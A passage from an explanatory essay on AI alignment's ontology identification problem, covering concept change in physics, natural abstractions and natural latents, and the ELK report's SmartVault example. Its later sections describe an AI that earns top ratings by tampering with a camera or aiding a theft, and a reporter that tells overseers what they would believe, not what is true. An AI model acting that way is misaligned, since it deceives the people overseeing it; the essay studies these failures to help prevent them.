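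Sometimes it doesn't. In Newton's physics a body's mass m appears in the formula for momentum, p = mv, and in the law of force, F = ma. Both go wrong at very high speeds. One repair is to define a "relativistic mass", M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Then p = Mv is correct at every speed, but F = Ma isn't. At 60% of the speed of light, M is 1.25m. The body does resist a sideways push as if it had a mass of 1.25m, but it resists a push along its direction of motion as if it had a mass of about 1.95m. The physicist Matt Strassler warns that people who think of Einstein's theory as Newton's plus relativistic mass will make all sorts of mistakes. (He has the two directions the wrong way round. F = Ma survives for a sideways force, such as the one that bends an electron's path in a magnetic field.)

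People also keep several incompatible descriptions and use each for its own purpose. An engineer can design a bridge with Newton's mechanics and correct a satellite's clock with Einstein's. Kuhn thought vocabularies could coexist like this as long as everyone in a conversation always knows which one they are using. This gets difficult when both descriptions apply to the same question. A judge describes a defendant as a person who made a choice, while a neurologist describes a brain in which each event causes the next. The two descriptions usually don't interfere with each other, but when a defendant has a tumour in a region of the brain that restrains impulses, the court has to give a single verdict with no agreed rule for which description takes priority.

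Communities can also settle on a usage, as physicists more or less did with mass. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that relativistic mass had been falling out of use for about fifteen years, as more and more physicists used "mass" for rest mass, m, alone. It attributes this to several journal articles over thirty-five years and to the habits of particle physicists. The dispute was fairly harmless because both sides predicted the same results for every experiment.

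A dispute is much harder to settle when people want different things done about the answer. In the discussion of Dai's post, someone who saw no crisis asked for a concrete moral problem of this kind and got two in reply: when a fetus or a baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether other animals can. More biological knowledge has not produced agreement on either. Even when people agree, they may be wrong, as slave-owning societies were in their settled idea of who counted as a full person.

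Some human wants hardly depend on a world model. The taste for sweetness requires no theory of sugar, so changes in chemical theory have never disturbed it. De Blanc rejected goals defined on sensor readings, but the tongue is a fairly good sensor for this purpose. It reacts to the substance itself, and people have found the taste of food much harder to fake than its look, though they eventually managed it. Roman cooks boiled down grape juice in lead pots, which added a sweet but poisonous lead salt to the syrup, a failure by anyone's standard. Saccharin, discovered in 1879, is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar and provides no energy. Many people choose it because it provides no energy and are happy with it, so it's a failure only if the point of liking sweet things was to get fed.

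### What Newton's "mass" referred to

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what happens to a word when the theory behind it changes. Kuhn called two theories incommensurable if no common language allows a full translation of both. He didn't mean that a supporter of one theory can't understand the other. A historian can learn Newton's vocabulary like a second language and become bilingual, and still be unable to replace each of Newton's sentences with a modern one that is true in exactly the same cases. (Quine had argued that many rival translations would fit equally well, whereas Kuhn thought that often none would.)

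If Kuhn is right, an AI could understand everything people say and still have concepts that no dictionary maps to theirs. This would rule out the simplest kind of τ, a list of matching terms. It's less of a problem for a τ that computes its answer, like the function in the vault example that searches a thousand cells for a diamond.

Another of Kuhn's examples is more worrying. Suppose some students learn "mass" through Newton's second law, F = ma, and then find the law of gravity by observation, while others learn "mass" through gravity and then find the second law by observation. Both groups apply the word to the same things and agree on every measurement. Then astronomers notice that the Moon's orbit doesn't quite fit the theory. The first group is willing to change the law of gravity but regards the second law as part of what "mass" means. The second group is willing to change the second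 law but regards the law of gravity as part of the meaning. Nobody could have detected this difference from how the groups used the word before. A person and a machine could likewise agree about diamonds in every case that anyone has checked, and then disagree about the first strange one.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked what Newton's word "mass" had referred to. Einstein's theory has two candidates, m and M, each with some of the properties Newton gave to mass. The quantity m is the same for every observer, while M gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity. Field's answer, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, was that the word partially referred to both but did not determinately refer to either. If so, some questions about how to carry over an old concept have no right answer, and a translation map can't fairly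 be expected to give one. This is one reason to judge τ only on unambiguous questions.

Some concepts, however, survive a change of theory. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a word keeps its referent when there are no other candidates nearby. He compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds 10 coins, because it can't hold 10.2. When candidates are close together, a small change in the theory can change which one the word refers to.

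This helps explain why human repairs work as well as they do, and when they might stop working. For most of history, few things tasted sweet but contained no nourishment, so a rough concept of sweet food was good enough. Then chemists went looking for such things and found them. An agent that searches hard for whatever satisfies a definition will do the same on a larger scale, and find near-diamonds that nobody previously had reason to distinguish from diamonds.

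Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, defends a more formal result in the same spirit. He argues that, under certain conditions, when a later theory succeeds in a domain where an old one did, the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond to terms of the new one. He applies this even to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, but the correspondence holds only within the old domain. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, similarly selects the terms whose referents can be specified within the range where the theory was accurate. Neither result shows that human concepts would still correspond to an AI's once the AI leaves that range.

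### What a robust solution would have to do

A robust solution to ontology identification would have to keep giving correct answers without case-by-case repair, even in situations nobody has met and while a strong optimiser searches for whatever the solution scores highest. It need not settle borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 is carbon. The human methods fall short of this standard, which people have seldom needed to meet.

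Some made-up numbers show how much difference the search makes. Suppose a fix gives the wrong answer in 1 of every 10,000 situations, independently of one another. The chance of at least one error in n situations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

| Situations or plans | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

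With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a person who meets 100 such situations has about a 1% chance of running into an error, so they will most likely never find out that the fix was faulty. An agent that compares a million plans misjudges about 100 of them. If it picked a plan at random, it would pick a misjudged one only once in 10,000 times, but it picks the plan with the highest score. If the errors give the misjudged plans higher scores than every correctly judged plan, the agent is practically certain to choose one of the 100. To bring its risk down to 1%, the developers would have to reduce the error rate to about 1 in 100 million.

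The assumptions about errors matter a good deal here. Many errors would lower a plan's score, which would only make the agent miss a few good plans. But if just one error in ten raises the score, that still leaves about 10 overrated plans to choose from. The size of the errors matters more. If honest plans score anywhere between 0 and 1, an error that adds 0.01 does little harm, because a plan that wins with its help must really be worth about 0.99. An error is dangerous when it gives a worthless plan a top score, as a reward based on video does with the photograph of the diamond.

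Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the million plans are all variations on 100 ideas, and the fix is either right or wrong about each idea as a whole, the risk is back to about 1%. This could make a great difference in practice, but it doesn't help in the worst case, because a search can also move towards the errors. Once it has found one plan with a surprisingly high score, it will try more like it.

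### Whether human-style fixes would be enough

Human fixes have been good enough so far, but mostly in easy cases. One of Dai's readers noted, for example, that learning that apples consist of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that people who write about these crises tend to choose examples with a fairly obvious resolution, and offers one that its author would not know how to resolve. People also judge their past repairs by the concepts they ended up with, which is bound to make the repairs look better. Relying on this record for AI means assuming that future situations will be about as familiar as past ones, and that nothing will search them much harder than people have.

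A better reply is that AI systems could repair their concepts together with us as they go. Nobody decided in advance what to say about egg-laying mammals, and it did no harm to wait until someone found one. This reply assumes that somebody notices when a concept needs repair. Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's 2011 list of what might happen to an AI in an ontological crisis. Armstrong rates an AI that can no longer make sense of the world, much like Dai's crashed robot, as no danger at all. He gives the highest danger rating to an AI whose utility function has picked up a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change.

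Joint repair also takes time. The physicists had thirty-five years to argue about one word, and nothing irreversible happened while they did. Kuhn pointed out that people can replace only so many of the examples from which they learned a vocabulary before the vocabulary stops working, so they have to make the changes a few at a time. The AI also has to put its question in terms people understand. "May I replace the diamond with a photograph?" is easy to answer, but an AI that can ask it has already translated its plan into those terms. The reply is therefore most convincing for systems whose concepts are still close to ours and that can explain the awkward cases before acting on them.

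The remaining reply is to optimise less. By the arithmetic above, an agent that compares 100 plans instead of a million runs the same 1% risk as the person, with the same faulty fix. This lowers the standard a great deal and requires no progress on translation. But it assumes that developers will accept the worse plans that come from a weaker search, even when a competitor doesn't, and that they have counted all the searching. Ten thousand agents that compare 100 plans each compare a million in total, and about 100 of the agents will have a misjudged plan to choose from. Because those mistakes are scattered, people have a chance to catch the first few and correct the rest. Training is also a search. If developers try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best, they may select for errors in the score before the agent compares any plans.

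## The case that capable minds share most concepts: natural abstractions, from 2020

A translation map would need far less correction if people and AI systems already shared most of their concepts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued since 2020 that this is likely, because the structure of the world makes some ways of summarising it better than others.

*The Pointers Problem* (2020), his version of the translation problem, starts from the fact that most of what people value, such as trees, cars and other people, consists of latent variables in their world models. People care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, a woman may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though she will never find out.

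Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures from several possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some worlds, a genocide is happening in a remote country. She ranks such a world low only if she notices the mass graves, most likely in a picture of a news broadcast, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides that go unreported. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those. But then she has to predict the results with her own world model, and some actions won't fit into it, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

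So the AI can use her world model, which may predict badly, or its own, which may lack the variables she cares about. Some of those variables may not correspond to anything, such as the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth calls the problem of finding which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in hers the "pointers problem". For the AI's world model, the solution is τ.

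There is probably no answer for ghosts, but Wentworth thinks there is one for "tree". Trees grow in many places, and examining one tells you something about the others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions.

### Why a network would have a variable for trees

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest as well as anything could, but it would have no variable for trees, just as AIXI's best program might have none for diamonds. Still, researchers often find such a variable in neural networks that learned only to predict. It is a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, that responds to trees, and it appears across a fair variety of network designs and datasets.

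In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explains this by describing "tree" as a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away. The exact position of each molecule in a tree affects distant objects in principle, but the random motion of the air in between wipes out the signal. A network has limited capacity to pass information from one part of its computation to another, so it benefits from passing on only the summary. The molecular simulation has no such limit, so it doesn't need summaries.

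He thought this would probably hold for human values too. They are a jumble of rules that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but a tree is also a messy product of evolution, and "tree" summarizes it well. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values. He later clarified that this estimate covered the things people value, and raised it to at least 85%, but he was less certain about the values themselves. A network could have simple variables for people, food and pain without having one for how people would trade them off against each other.

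Suppose the network does contain human values in a simple form. Developers who then train a system on human ratings are using a proxy for what they want, since raters make mistakes. The system might still score well by using its existing representation of human values. This requires ratings that are good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out how the raters decide. If it does work that out, it becomes a human simulator. Wentworth admitted that there might be no amount of noise that satisfies both requirements. He gave this step a 10–20% chance, or 7–14% after multiplying by the original 70%, and he put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

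### A version of the hypothesis that could be false

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, each of which could be wrong:

- For most parts of the world, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. This is false if predictions about distant things keep improving as an observer adds microscopic detail.
- Most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. This is false if many of them leave out information that matters at a distance, or depend on peculiarities of the human mind.
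- A wide range of systems that learn to predict will represent the same summaries in a simple form. This is false if networks that predict equally well often have no simple function of their activations that picks out trees.

Researchers can test the claim about learning systems by comparing trained networks, and several groups have done so.

A box of gas, which Wentworth discusses in *The Plan* (2025), best illustrates the claim about the world. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows by some factor. An observer who began with slightly imperfect measurements soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules, and is left with only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Nate Soares, in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), points out that a somewhat cleverer observer doesn't predict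 any better. There is nothing to gain between understanding the energy of the gas and simulating it perfectly, so even a superintelligence has to use energy or something equivalent. Wentworth bets that "tree" resembles "energy" in this respect, though with less sharp boundaries.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when such agreement is certain. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain how the parts are related, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, that function is the part of τ that handles one of her concepts.

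The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. The second is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable Λ is a natural latent of a two-part system if you can work it out from either part alone and if, once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. Temperature is roughly a natural latent in a gas that has settled down. Every sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, knowing about the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant one.

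Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, since otherwise it wouldn't fully explain how the parts are related. They then show that if Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. The proof is short when there are only two parts and no errors. For any fixed value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ_A, so they always agree. If independent quantities varied, they would sometimes differ, so these two must be constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A.

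Natural latents are also the only latents that give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more from it about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition.

Only Alice's latent needs to be natural. Bob's world model may be far more detailed than hers and include variables she has never thought of, and the translation τ still exists. τ translates the machine's description into the human one, which is the direction alignment needs. But the theorem does not provide τ, which could be extremely long, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

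### A coin with a bias of 0.7

Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.7, and Alice and Bob, who don't know this, watch 1,000 flips. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the rest. The share of heads in either half will typically differ from 0.7 by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

so the two halves might give 0.71 and 0.69. This makes the bias approximately redundant. It also mediates, because somebody who knew that the bias was 0.7 would learn nothing about the second half from seeing the first.

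Alice records the probability of heads, 0.7. Bob records the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Alice can recover her number from his as 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)) ≈ 0.70. If Bob instead kept a list of the first 500 flips, she could count the heads and estimate the probability to within about 0.02. He can't leave out all information about the bias, because then he couldn't explain why the two halves are so alike.

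The result depends on how they divide the flips. If every flip counts as a separate part, redundancy fails badly, because a single flip hardly distinguishes a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.6, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks. A latent is therefore natural only relative to some division of the world into parts, and their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on that division.

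Strictly speaking, the bias isn't a natural latent even here. No finite number of flips determines all its decimal places. Alice can round it, which makes it easier to recover from either half, but then the first half still gives some information about the digits she dropped, and those digits affect the second half. The theorem is useful in practice because it allows for such errors. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ_A, in bits, that remains on average for someone who sees only one of the two parts. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once Λ_B is known. Then Alice's remaining uncertainty, given Bob's latent, satisfies

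H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

To see why, suppose Alice knows Λ_B and then looks at X₁, which leaves her with at most ε_red of uncertainty about Λ_A. She cannot have learned more from X₁ about Λ_A alone than about X₂ and Λ_A together. She learned at most ε_med about X₂, plus at most another ε_red about Λ_A, because X₂ almost determines Λ_A.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar example, in which Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether the first has more heads or tails (its median). She initially considers every bias equally likely. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell what she noted, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where the two batches can easily have different majorities. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so knowing it leaves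 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her note. Because her note follows exactly from the first batch, a more careful calculation lowers this limit to 0.058 bits.

Not every pair of variables has a useful natural latent. Suppose two fair coins are rigged to agree 90% of the time. Only a constant function of the first coin always equals a function of the second, and a constant doesn't explain why they agree. Alice could use the first coin as an approximate latent, but anyone who saw only the second would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound is then about 0.94 bits, and a fair coin contains only 1 bit, so the guarantee is almost useless.

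How much the theorem helps therefore depends on whether the concepts people care about are more like the coin's bias or the rigged pair. Wentworth and Lorell begin with some reasons for optimism, including that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that engineers can merge separate neural networks. These examples suggest that a good deal of convergence happens, but not that natural latents cause it.

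Sam Eisenstat proposed a related theory, condensation, in 2025. It describes how an agent could store what it knows about many variables in separate pieces, so that it can answer a question about a few of them by reading only the relevant pieces. For the coin, one piece would contain the bias, and two others would contain the order of heads and tails in each half. The hope is that agents storing information efficiently in this way will end up with corresponding pieces.

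### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth looked for a single difference in belief that would explain most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2022 Yudkowsky had called the thinking of AI systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth said that if he assumed the hypothesis failed, he too would find a 99% probability of doom entirely reasonable. He put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right at about 10–20%.

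Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than his earlier statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions, and least in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works. Whether a textbook is "easy to understand", for example, depends partly on what the reader finds difficult. An AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them, and have no single concept that matches ours. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility and human values both depend heavily on the thinker in this way. If he is right, an AI might well share our concept of diamond without sharing our concept of what a diamond's owner would want done with it.

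Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether this was only a matter of degree, since people's minds also differ from one another. Lucius Bushnaq argued that an AI that predicts people needs to represent what they want, even where they fail to put it into words, just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps in predicting students' mistakes. Another commenter doubted that there was a correct answer about what people want, because neither their stated values nor the preferences they reveal through their behaviour extend coherently to very unfamiliar circumstances. Bushnaq's argument seems strong for the concepts people apply today, but much weaker for how they would extend them to situations they have never met.

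Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a concept even when a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He would rather find the concept inside the network and redirect the system's planning towards it.

Other commenters discussed an imagined AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. One saw no great problem with it, because an AI that could predict how a person would answer "Is this part of the company?" could act as though it understood the word "company". Wentworth replied that the AI would also represent its goal in its own ontology, so it might be very good at pursuing something slightly different from what people had asked for.

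Another commenter explained how this could happen. Developers train the AI to predict a philosopher's moral judgments. They cannot point to the philosopher among the fields, so they can only correct the AI when its predictions are wrong. The AI may learn to predict the sound waves in a certain region of the room, which works perfectly as long as he is standing there. After he leaves, the rule still produces an output that the AI can maximise, but that output no longer has anything to do with morality.

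The reply was that the AI would have had constant practice at inferring people's opinions from the fields. Developers also test their systems on data held back from training, and if performance dropped on new data, they would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. The commenter who gave the philosopher example acknowledged that no real computer could run such a model, but defended it as a worst case.

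This makes the example a poor objection to Wentworth, whose argument relies on real networks having limited capacity. He had already made a similar point about the simulated forest. The theorem applies even to this AI if it makes the same predictions as people, because the complete state of the fields mediates between any two parts of the world. Every natural latent is therefore a function of that state. A correct τ exists, but it may be impractically long, and nothing in the philosopher's training procedure would select it.

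### Soares's objections and the choice of description

Soares reviewed this approach sympathetically, since he had arrived at it independently some years before and had hopes for it. But the mathematics Wentworth showed him did not impress him. The theorem he examined concerns the information that survives when each variable in an infinite collection is repeatedly redrawn at random, given the values of all the others. Wentworth claimed that, given this surviving information, variables far enough along in any sequence provide no further information about the rest. Soares found that the result required infinitely many variables and had no useful version for a finite number. He had hoped to learn something about concepts such as "window", which apply to only finitely many objects.

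Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it needs only two variables and its errors are explicit. It does less to address another of Soares's worries. Soares noticed that one proposal, to define a window by the properties you could infer from all the other windows, seems to require knowing which things are windows. The 2025 theorem similarly assumes that somebody has already divided the world into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth says natural latents can also help sort things into clusters, but this is only a partial solution.

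An objection from the philosophy of physics is that even describing the gas requires choices that the physics doesn't settle. To define its entropy, physicists count the microscopic states that look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists must first divide their possible values into cells, and the entropy depends on the cell size. Temperature corresponds to the average energy of motion of the molecules in an ideal gas, but to something else in radiation. To show rigorously that Newton's theory of gravity is a limit of Einstein's, mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory in a new geometric form. If even textbook reductions of one theory to another depend on the observer's choices, people and AI systems might choose differently. Current networks may agree with one another only because they all learned from photographs and text that people produced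 at a human scale.

Not all of this counts against Wentworth. The variables in his example, energy, volume and the number of molecules, don't depend on the size of the cells. Temperature also doesn't need the same microscopic basis in every system, because the conditions for a natural latent concern how a system's parts are related, whatever they are made of. The objection is stronger against the assumption that both agents divide up the world in the same way.

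However, alignment might not require agreement about the deep structure of reality. An AI could share our concepts at the human scale just because it learned from human data, and for many purposes this would be enough. This argument would be less reassuring for a system that learned mainly from instrument data about scales people never deal with directly.

### Concepts that depend on the mind, and what remains to be done

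A commenter on *The Plan* thinks the hypothesis is true in general but fails for some of the concepts that matter most. "Love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for creatures with human minds but not for AI systems, and so may the way people would revise their values as they became wiser. This is close to Yudkowsky's view, and Wentworth's comparison with trees doesn't fully answer it. Any observer with a microscope can see the mess inside a tree, but what makes a joke funny depends partly on the person who laughs. Bushnaq's argument implies that an AI would still need some concept of humor to predict the laughter, but its concept could fail for jokes unlike any that people have told.

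In 2025, Wentworth considered natural latents a major foothold but thought much more remained to be explained. They specify what information has to pass between parts of a system, but provide much less detail about how to represent it or about the laws that connect high-level variables. For a gas, they might identify temperature and pressure as the right variables without giving the equation that relates them. It was even less clear how trained networks represent the structure of their environment. By then he and Lorell had mostly moved on to looking for the next idea.

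They would like to explain why nearly every technical description, from circuits to software, takes the form of boxes joined by lines, and they wonder whether natural abstractions in general have this form. A reader suggested instead that people describe things this way because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If the reader is right, an AI without this limit might have no reason to use the same format.

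Readers also questioned the last step of Wentworth's plan, in which researchers find a suitable target among the AI's concepts and redirect its search towards that target. One argued that values are spread throughout a mind, in its habits, drives and principles. This critic gave the example of a person on a desert island whose mind is edited so that they spend the next fifty years on one problem in number theory. The person would eventually ask why they were doing it, and it would be hard to remove that question without also removing the curiosity they need to solve the problem. Another reader replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had quite different goals, so the ability to plan must be fairly separate from the goals. The critic accepted that an edit might work for ten minutes but doubted it could last fifty years.

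## The worst case set out: the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report, 2021

Even if a trained network contains something close to the human concept of a diamond, its developers still have to get it to tell them where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their December 2021 report, they want to train a model to report what it knows about events its sensors don't show, and they do not assume that the model's concepts resemble ours. ARC described the report's main contribution as a large number of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

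### The vault and its reporter

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the devices. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second network rates highest.

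Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters judge only the video, and the trick with the photograph can earn a top rating. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), which explains the report to general readers, warns against thinking that the thief has outwitted the AI. The AI might be able to stop him easily, but its training rewarded reassuring pictures, and helping him with the photograph is one way to produce them.

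More cameras and more attentive raters would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all, and owners would have to keep adding defenses against their own security system. The predictor has to represent the photograph somehow, so they instead add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

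The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. The developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that anyone can see what happened from the video and the AI's actions. This AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The developers hope that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things they can't follow.

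### Two reporters with the same score

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. Given the video and the actions, the predictor works out probabilities for all its other variables. A person does the same with variables such as "the diamond is in the room" and "someone has tampered with the camera".

The reporter they want is the direct translator. It takes what the predictor has inferred, applies the translation map τ to get values for the human variables, and reads off the answer. The reporter they fear is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would infer from them. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" in five situations:

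| Situation | Diamond present | Camera shows diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no | yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and its edges show | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| A guard puts a cloth over the diamond | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
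| A thief takes the diamond behind a flawless fake image | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The cases with the visible photograph and the cloth rule out a reporter that repeats what the camera shows. They don't rule out the human simulator, because anyone watching those videos would get the answer right. Both remaining reporters answer all four training cases correctly. Their answers differ only when a person couldn't notice the tampering, so adding more cases like the first four would not distinguish them.

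The human simulator's mistake can come from sound reasoning. Suppose that, before watching the video, a person gives a 99% chance that the diamond stays put, a 0.99% chance of a theft that the camera would show, and a 0.01% chance of a theft hidden by a flawless fake. A normal-looking video rules out the visible theft, so the person should now be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 99.99% sure that the diamond is safe. But the predictor can follow the action sequence, and may give the fake a probability of 98%. The direct translator would then report a 2% chance that the diamond is safe, while the human simulator would report 99.99%.

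Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them. If people mislabel five cases in a million, the direct translator will disagree with the labels five times, so a procedure that minimises disagreement will favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest remedies such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having another AI point out possible errors. For most of the report they assume perfect labels, because the two reporters would still match the labels equally well. This is consistent with a theorem that Friedl and colleagues later proved.

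According to the report, de Blanc's 2011 procedure would also translate a state with undetectable tampering into the state it imitates, because that translation reproduces the human model's predictions exactly.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a situation where it fails. In the round above, the builder proposed training on easy questions, hoping to get the direct translator. The breaker supposed that the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets, and replied that training might produce the human simulator instead.

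The builder can still argue that the breaker's story is impossible, and can keep asking for more detail to try to expose a contradiction. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes playing both sides himself and gives an example of a story that broke down. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. But such an AI would have to simulate its own computer in the same detail, which is impossible. This helped only temporarily, because an AI could reason more loosely about some parts of the world and still use concepts that people don't have.

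A counterexample can be very unlikely and still count, as *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* emphasises. However, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it "knows" the answer is wrong. The report doesn't formally define knowledge, but it accepts evidence such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the diamond and enables the model to predict the video well. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything isn't a useful counterexample, because ordinary methods for discouraging needlessly complicated rules should prevent it.

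The counterexamples are informal, but Christiano and colleagues think they could make them precise, and do so for one case using the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which simple rules determine each cell's next state from its eight neighbours. In their version, the predictor models individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People notice and name objects that always add five to the count and drift diagonally. Each one is a particular pattern of five live cells. The direct translator finds the probability that there is one at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the pattern there at that time. Nobody has a general definition of a correct τ, but in this case it's clear what the correct τ does.

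### Why work on the worst case

Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case partly because they fear that a strategy could fail soon after AI systems surpass people, and partly because they think the worst case may be easier to study. A researcher can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, using examples simple enough to reason about. Current models may also be too weak to show some of the failures. Developers could refuse to build AI systems whose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to build such systems if they work well.

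Many people object that real networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do something similar at least some of the time. He also doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. A large, messy network is more likely to have some parts that people can easily understand, but less likely to be made up entirely of such parts.

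This is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't conclusive. Wentworth's argument for natural abstractions relies on real networks' limited capacity to pass information from one part of the computation to another, a limit that an arbitrary Bayes net may lack. A method that used this limit could fail on the Bayes net and still work on every network anyone trains. Christiano and colleagues would count it as a failure, though developers might be very happy with it.

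The game can also lead researchers to a contorted strategy that handles exotic failures well but likely ones poorly, because each counterexample adds a speculative danger that the next strategy has to handle. Christiano partly allows for this by wanting theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only the experiments would matter. In the 2021 report, he gave about a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year.

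### Better training data

The human simulator does as well as the direct translator because a viewer could have worked out every label. In the next three strategies, the builder tries to produce labels that draw on more knowledge than the viewer has.

The builder first asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three weaknesses at random and checks them will include that one only 3% of the time, and will otherwise conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer will therefore often disagree with the operator's labels, and the direct translator will do better.

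The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. The operator and this observer use the same concepts, so the observer can find any trick that the operator can invent. In practice, no reporter could draw every possible conclusion from the human model, but this one only has to do as well as the predictor. If the operator's trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer, so the two reporters again do equally well. Later, the AI may use a fact about transistors that nobody knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Even the most thorough observer would then say that the diamond is safe.

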